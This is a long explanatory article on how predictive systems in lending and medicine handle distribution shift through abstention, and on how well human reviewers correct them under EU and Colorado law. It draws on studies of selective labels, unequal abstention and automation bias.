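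Much of the abstention under milder shifts came from having too few comparable cases. When a few calibration cases carry most of the weight, they are no more informative than a small sample. The method abstained on 54% of new cases when the effective sample was 12, and on 1% or fewer when it was above 120. A hospital with few patients from some group would therefore get mostly unlimited ranges for that group, even if it knew the weights exactly.

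Repeated measurements can make a sample look larger than it is. Lawal and colleagues found that conformal ranges for engines missed the true value 2 to 6 percentage points more often when they were calibrated on new readings from engines the model had already seen than when they were calibrated on engines it had never seen. The sepsis models score a patient many times during one stay, so a hospital that recalibrates one should set aside all the data from some patients for calibration.

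### Unfamiliar people and familiar-looking ones

A common test for unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new case is from the most similar past cases. It flags any case that is further away than, say, 95% of ordinary cases, so it also flags about 5% of ordinary cases.

An applicant from abroad with a steady income and no debts might be unfamiliar to the system but easy to judge, while someone with a typical file might be about to lose a job. In the study by Saeed and colleagues, distance from the training data was little or no better than chance at ranking wrong answers above right ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. A test that compared the mix of the last 50 answers with the usual mix detected 95% to 99% of changes in the base rate, which monitors of confidence and distance missed. Vara's check on the share of scans labelled normal works on the same principle.

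A change in the link between facts and outcome is harder to detect because every file can look normal, as the files of borrowers in forbearance did. No test of the files alone can reveal the change. Weighting can't correct the error either, because it changes how much each past case counts but not how its facts were related to the outcome.

Lawal and colleagues studied a cheap air-pollution sensor on an Italian street. They trained models on its readings from before December 2004 and used them through the winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded to carbon monoxide. On held-out readings from before the change, the ranges from all the methods they followed contained the true value 93% to 97% of the time. From December to March, one method's ranges contained it only 69% to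 74% of the time. The weighted method abstained on 68% of the later readings and was right on 95% of the rest, though this good result was not guaranteed. Only a comparison with the accurate reference instrument beside the sensor revealed the problem, and lenders and courts have no such instrument.

### Learning under arbitrary shift

Allowing a system to abstain makes it possible to guarantee accuracy on people who may differ from the training data in any way at all, which no method can do otherwise. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) builds on a framework that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020. The learner gets past cases with outcomes and new cases without them. It must make few errors on the new cases it answers and rarely abstain on cases like the old ones.

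A learner can decide when to answer and when to abstain by comparing all the rules that fit the past data. Suppose every past borrower was an employee, and two rules fit the records equally well. One approves anyone whose debts are below 40% of income. The other does the same but refuses the self-employed. The rules agree about employees, so the learner answers those cases. They disagree about a self-employed applicant with low debts, and nothing in the data shows which rule is right, so the learner abstains.

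Checking every possible rule would be impractical. Goel and colleagues extend the framework to sequences of decisions, such as the steps of a treatment, and show that a small panel of rules is enough. The system acts while the whole panel agrees with it and stops at the first disagreement. Their proof uses a counting argument like the one behind conformal prediction. If the 19 rules on a panel and one further rule come from the same random draw, the further rule has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the first to disagree. The size of the panel therefore depends on how many missed warnings are acceptable, not on how many rules exist or how long the treatment lasts.

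The learner is guaranteed to answer most cases like the old ones, but nothing limits how many new ones it may decline. If the new population has nothing in common with the old, it has to decline all of them, even with unlimited past data. The basic result also assumes that the right decision for given facts stays the same. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as that assumption fails, but the system gets no signal that it has failed. The "arbitrary" shift therefore covers only changes in which people the system sees, and a borrower whose clean record no longer means what it used to is still a problem. The work is theoretical, and to use it a bank would also have to find a set of rules that it trusts to include the right one.

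### When only some people were tested

All these methods learn from people whose outcomes were recorded. Ulichney and Coston tested their estimate of a model's future error on real hospital decisions from a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions. They trained a model at one hospital to predict four laboratory findings and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. The outcomes existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For a marker of heart trouble, an estimate that corrected for missing tests but ignored the change in patients gave clearly lower errors than their full method at two of the three hospitals.

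Nobody can say which estimate was right, because the untested patients have no results. In simulations with known outcomes, the full method became increasingly biased when the choice of whom to test depended on something that wasn't in the data.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how much worse models can perform on patients who were not tested. The researchers trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient needed a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors can confirm the blockage only by catheterisation, in which they thread a tube into the heart's arteries. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUCs for a serious heart problem or death within 30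 days were 0.381 to 0.478, which means that the models more often than not rated patients who had these outcomes as safer than patients who did not.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal trace and 100 of them have heart disease that an ECG can't show. Doctors test 60% of these 100 because of chest pain or blood results, and only 5% of the healthy ones. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal trace, 300 of them have disease, and doctors test 90% of everyone in the group:

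| | Normal trace | Abnormal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients with disease | 60 of 105 (57%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Untested patients with disease | 40 of 895 (4%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained only on the traces of tested patients learns that a normal trace means higher risk than an abnormal one. It would be well calibrated on those patients and would pass any check that used their outcomes, but it would be wrong about untested patients. Selective prediction wouldn't help, because the model's confidence could be highest on the cases with the largest errors.

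The two AUC ranges are for different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable, and a serious heart problem within 30 days is an imperfect sign of a missed blockage. But the results varied by diagnosis as the explanation predicts. Models trained on three types of heart attack, which more often show on an ECG, still had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. In the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a serious problem or died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% in the tenth it rated most at risk.

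In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues found that weighting patients by their chance of being tested, as estimated from the model's inputs, did not prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true chance did, but that chance depended on information missing from those inputs. They advise choosing an outcome that can be detected from the inputs and checking the model on people outside the testing pathway. A lender that interviews applicants but records only their credit files could face the same reversal, because the applicants it approves despite poor files are those who impressed the loan officer.

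### Unequal abstention

Abstention can also fall more heavily on some groups than others. Models tend to be less certain about groups with few or incomplete records, so a single confidence threshold refers more of their members. In work from 2021 that Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, discuss, Jones and colleagues found that selective prediction can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. It can even make a group's answers less accurate than they were when the system answered everyone. These invented figures show how:

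| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 100 |
| Right when the system answers everyone | 900 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| Cases above the confidence threshold | 800 | 50 |
| Right among those | 780 (97.5%) | 35 (70%) |

With the threshold, overall accuracy rises from 89% to 96%, but in the smaller group the system refers half of the people and is less accurate about the rest, because its confidence doesn't track its errors there. A company that checked only overall accuracy would miss this problem. Publishing coverage and selective risk for each group would reveal it.

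Sargeant and colleagues consider how British law would apply to a hypothetical lender whose past records cover women poorly, making its model less certain about them. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions from its staff, more women than men go through a slower and less consistent process. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and a confidence threshold could be such a rule. If low confidence were a close enough proxy for sex, the threshold might count as direct discrimination, for which the Act allows almost no justification.

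Sargeant and colleagues propose selective friction instead of abstention. The loan officer always sees the prediction, and when confidence is low, a warning with the confidence figure appears beside it. This keeps information that abstention would hide and gives the officer a reason to slow down. But they acknowledge that people often misread confidence figures, and that an officer may follow a doubtful prediction anyway or override it out of prejudice. They also assume that the figures are well calibrated, which is least likely for the groups they are worried about.

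They call selective abstention "not a lawful solution", although their analysis finds much the same legal risks in friction. Their case study has no data, so they have not tested whether a warning would lead to fairer loans than withholding the prediction. The answer probably depends on how wrong the prediction is. A roughly correct estimate with a warning is still useful to the loan officer, but if the estimate is badly wrong, the officer may do better without it.

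A lender could set a separate threshold for each group to even out referrals, but treating people differently by sex or race may itself be direct discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues cite legal work that separates uncertainty caused by too little data or poor modelling, for which the modeller is responsible, from the unpredictability of life. A lender can collect more data about an applicant by recording rent payments, for example, or by making small test loans. Withholding a prediction or attaching a warning to it doesn't add any data.

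## Human review of the cases a system cannot settle

Abstention helps only if the person who takes over the case judges it better than the system would have. Most laws on automated decisions give people access to a human reviewer, or make companies appoint one, but set no standard for how accurate the reviewer must be.

### What the EU's AI Act expects of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reverse an output, stop the system, or decide not to use it in a given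 case.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, hospital or employer that uses a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organization must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights. If the organization controls the input data, it must make sure they are "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already in financial law. The article doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer may handle or set a minimum time for each one.

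In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility between providers and users as asymmetric. Providers must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias. But the bank or hospital using the system decides how many files a reviewer gets and whether a manager questions every override, and these decisions probably matter more.

*Article 15* covers accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the "relevant" measures in its instructions, so they could publish an AUC and omit calibration. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats distribution shift as a matter of robustness and gives a new X-ray machine as a possible cause. Providers may, but need not, use "backup or fail-safe plans" to achieve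 robustness, and such a plan could include abstaining on unfamiliar cases.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the earlier date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. The later date covers AI built into products that EU safety law regulates, including many medical devices.

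### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

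The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), on the German credit agency SCHUFA, arose from a version of this argument. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

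The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, National Law Review reports. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) calls the ruling the court's first interpretation of Article 22. A loan officer who signs off every recommendation therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. But the phrase "draws strongly" leaves unclear how often a lender's staff would have to depart from a score before it stopped being the decision.

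Germany's law on scoring allows a company to use a probability only if a recognised statistical method shows that the data behind it are relevant. A score could pass this relevance test even if its probabilities were years out of date.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change. Even if Article 22 stays as it is, its right to human intervention mainly helps people who ask for it, and few patients appealed when an insurer refused to pay for their care.

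### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

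The replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements mostly concern transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

The European provisions don't require a system to be able to abstain, and no such duty appears in the law firms' accounts of Colorado's law. The AI Act comes closest, but it gives the overseer the power to withhold judgment, and the overseer first has to notice that something is wrong.

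### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some reviewers notice when a score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate ("screen in") each report of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which the county's software calculates from public records on the family. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it. The software shows a score only when it has enough information, which was 92.5% of the time.

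For part of this period, a fault made the software read some facts as zero, so the screen showed wrong scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with a "mandatory" label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

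This is good evidence that people can correct a machine in real, serious cases, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Screeners heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct values where the software had read zeros. They had also learned the job before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't tell whether people hired later would do as well.

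The result also has limits. Screeners still followed most of the mistaken "mandatory" labels. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a case with a correct score of 17 is not low risk. Below the top of the scale, screeners showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, so some families faced unnecessary investigations. The "correct" score is also only a prediction, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right.

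De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but often followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In both settings, people were better at catching errors in one direction than in the other, so a system's overall override rate can obscure which kind of error reviewers miss.

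### Doctors who followed bad advice

Clinicians have done worse in experiments where researchers gave them bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so teaching people about its mistakes is apparently not enough to prevent this.

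If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the drop on the altered cases was about 23 points. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice.

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), suggests that it is. The 457 American clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model didn't clearly help. This experiment also used written cases, with no patient to examine, so doctors on a ward might catch more of the errors.

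### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers can also get worse at the job because a system usually does it for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software that points out possible polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the software was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

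The 19 doctors were experienced, so the decline wasn't due to a lack of training. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients examined without the software in the second period may have differed from earlier ones. The doctors may also have been busier. The result is a serious warning, but one study of this kind can't prove that the software caused the decline.

A referral system could have a similar effect. If it decides all the ordinary cases, a new loan officer sees only the strange ones and may never learn what an ordinary applicant looks like. To remedy this, the lender could send reviewers some ordinary cases to judge without seeing the system's answer. This would also show the lender how accurate the reviewers are.

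### How much of the prediction to show

Reviewers can also rely on a system too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found it in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will return to court. Lending is also a forecasting task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias, they note, in tasks with an answer that someone could check at the time, such as diagnosing a patient or monitoring a cockpit.

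Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing loan officers only whether an applicant's predicted chance of repaying is above a threshold, instead of the exact figure, such as 60% or 95%.

Showing a loan officer less information can lead to better decisions. Suppose the model already uses every fact on the form, so the officer's own impression adds nothing, but she gives it equal weight anyway. The model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, and her impression is 30%. She averages them, gets 45% and refuses a loan she should have approved. If she sees only "above 50%", she might take this to mean about 80%, the typical figure for applicants the model scores above 50%. Her average is then 55%, and she approves.

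The same message can do harm. If the model's estimate is 95% and her impression is 10%, she averages 52.5% when she sees the full figure, and approves. When she sees only the "above 50%" message, her average is 45%, and she refuses. Coarsening therefore helps only if the first kind of case is more common.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best threshold is usually close to the one a lender would use if it followed the model alone. If a bad loan costs C and a good one earns B, approving has a positive expected value when the chance of repayment p satisfies

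pB − (1 − p)C > 0, or p > C/(B + C).

The threshold is 50% when a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, and 80% when it costs four times as much. This result holds approximately if a small change in the threshold hardly affects who follows the message, and if the people who follow it see much the same mix of applicants as everyone else.

The study tested the idea on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each specialist judged 50 simplified versions of real loan applications, ten with each kind of help, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The five kinds of help came in random order.

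| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full probability | 70% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Following the model every time would have been right in 82% of cases, and approving everyone in 66%. The 50% threshold beat the full probability by 4 points, or by about 3 after adjusting for the particular applications, and it saved about three seconds per decision. The other two thresholds gave no such gain, so simplifying a score may not help unless the threshold is chosen carefully.

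The specialists had no information that the model lacked, and the applicants came from the same pool as its training data. If the probabilities had drifted, a message that persuaded people to follow them would have made decisions worse. Showing only "above 50%" would also hide the doubt that led to a referral, whereas selective friction would draw attention to it. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which coarsening didn't help people check facts, so the benefit may depend on the task.

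### When review improves a decision

Allegheny's screeners differed most clearly from the loan specialists in the information they had. The screeners used the call and the full records to correct wrong scores. The specialists had only a shorter version of the model's own data, and when they disagreed with a well-calibrated model, they were, on average, mistaken. Before referring an applicant to an officer, a lender should therefore consider what the officer can find out. An officer who can phone the applicant about a gap in her employment may learn something that decides the case, but one who only rereads the form probably won't.

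Finding new facts takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on a machine's advice. They also cite research that found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions.

Reviewers also need to be free to act on what they find. Allegheny's screeners could close a "mandatory" case with a supervisor's approval, and they left about a third of these cases uninvestigated. NaviHealth's case managers were formally allowed to argue for a longer stay, but the 1% target made doing so risky. A company can comply with a rule that gives reviewers authority while its managers punish them for using it.

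Feedback is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The screeners corrected individual scores but apparently did not realise that the software had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have spotted it if the screen had shown the facts behind each score, though they might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the original records. A log of overrides could have helped, because a cluster of cases that staff thought were scored too low would have given someone a reason to look for a fault. Once a case is closed, the county can learn what happened next only if the family comes to its attention again.

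Feedback can also mislead reviewers, because people who see an algorithm repeat a mistake tend to lose trust in it, even where it is still more accurate than they are. Reviewers therefore need to see their own record next to the system's on the same kinds of case.

### Unaided people are often wrong too

A fair comparison of AI systems with human reviewers includes the reviewers' own errors. Doctors can be very badly calibrated. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American practitioners how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. The median answer was 50%, but the evidence put the figure between 3% and 9%. A hospital that asked these practitioners for probabilities on uncertain mammograms would get much worse estimates than a reasonably calibrated model could provide.

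The loan specialists were right only two percentage points more often than someone who approved every application would have been. People also disagree with one another, as when one bail judge releases a defendant whom another would have jailed.

Allegheny's figures suggest that a score can help even when it is imperfect. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted the software, but its selection of reports changed. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes may have contributed to this drop, but De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no policy change during that period.

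None of this helps when a system is wrong about an unusual person. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model on average can still be much more accurate in the few cases where she has information the model lacks, and those are the cases worth referring to her.

### Five hundred hours a month

If a lender decides 10,000 applications a month and its system refers 15% of them to human reviewers, 1,500 cases need review. At 20 minutes each, they take 500 hours, so the lender needs four reviewers who can each spend 125 hours a month on files. The loan specialists in the experiment spent about 43 seconds on each simplified application, and at that speed the 1,500 cases would take less than 18 hours. At either speed, the lender could truthfully tell a regulator that a person had reviewed every referred case.

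A distribution shift can make the problem worse by suddenly raising the number of referrals. If the share of applicants referred doubles to 30%, the work rises to 1,000 hours. With the same four reviewers, either the queue grows by 1,500 more applicants every month or reviewers spend only ten minutes on each file. Hospitals had a similar problem in the spring of 2020, when the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day more than doubled.

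Giving each case less time may be the wrong response. Suppose the system would be right about 60% of the referred cases, a reviewer with 20 minutes about 75%, and a reviewer with ten minutes about 65%. Reviewing all 3,000 cases for ten minutes each would prevent 150 errors. Reviewing half of them for 20 minutes each and accepting the system's answer on the rest would prevent 225 with the same staff. The lender would then have to choose which half to review, and it should give priority to applicants about whom a reviewer could learn something new. It should also tell the others that nobody has reviewed their case, so that they know to ask for a review.
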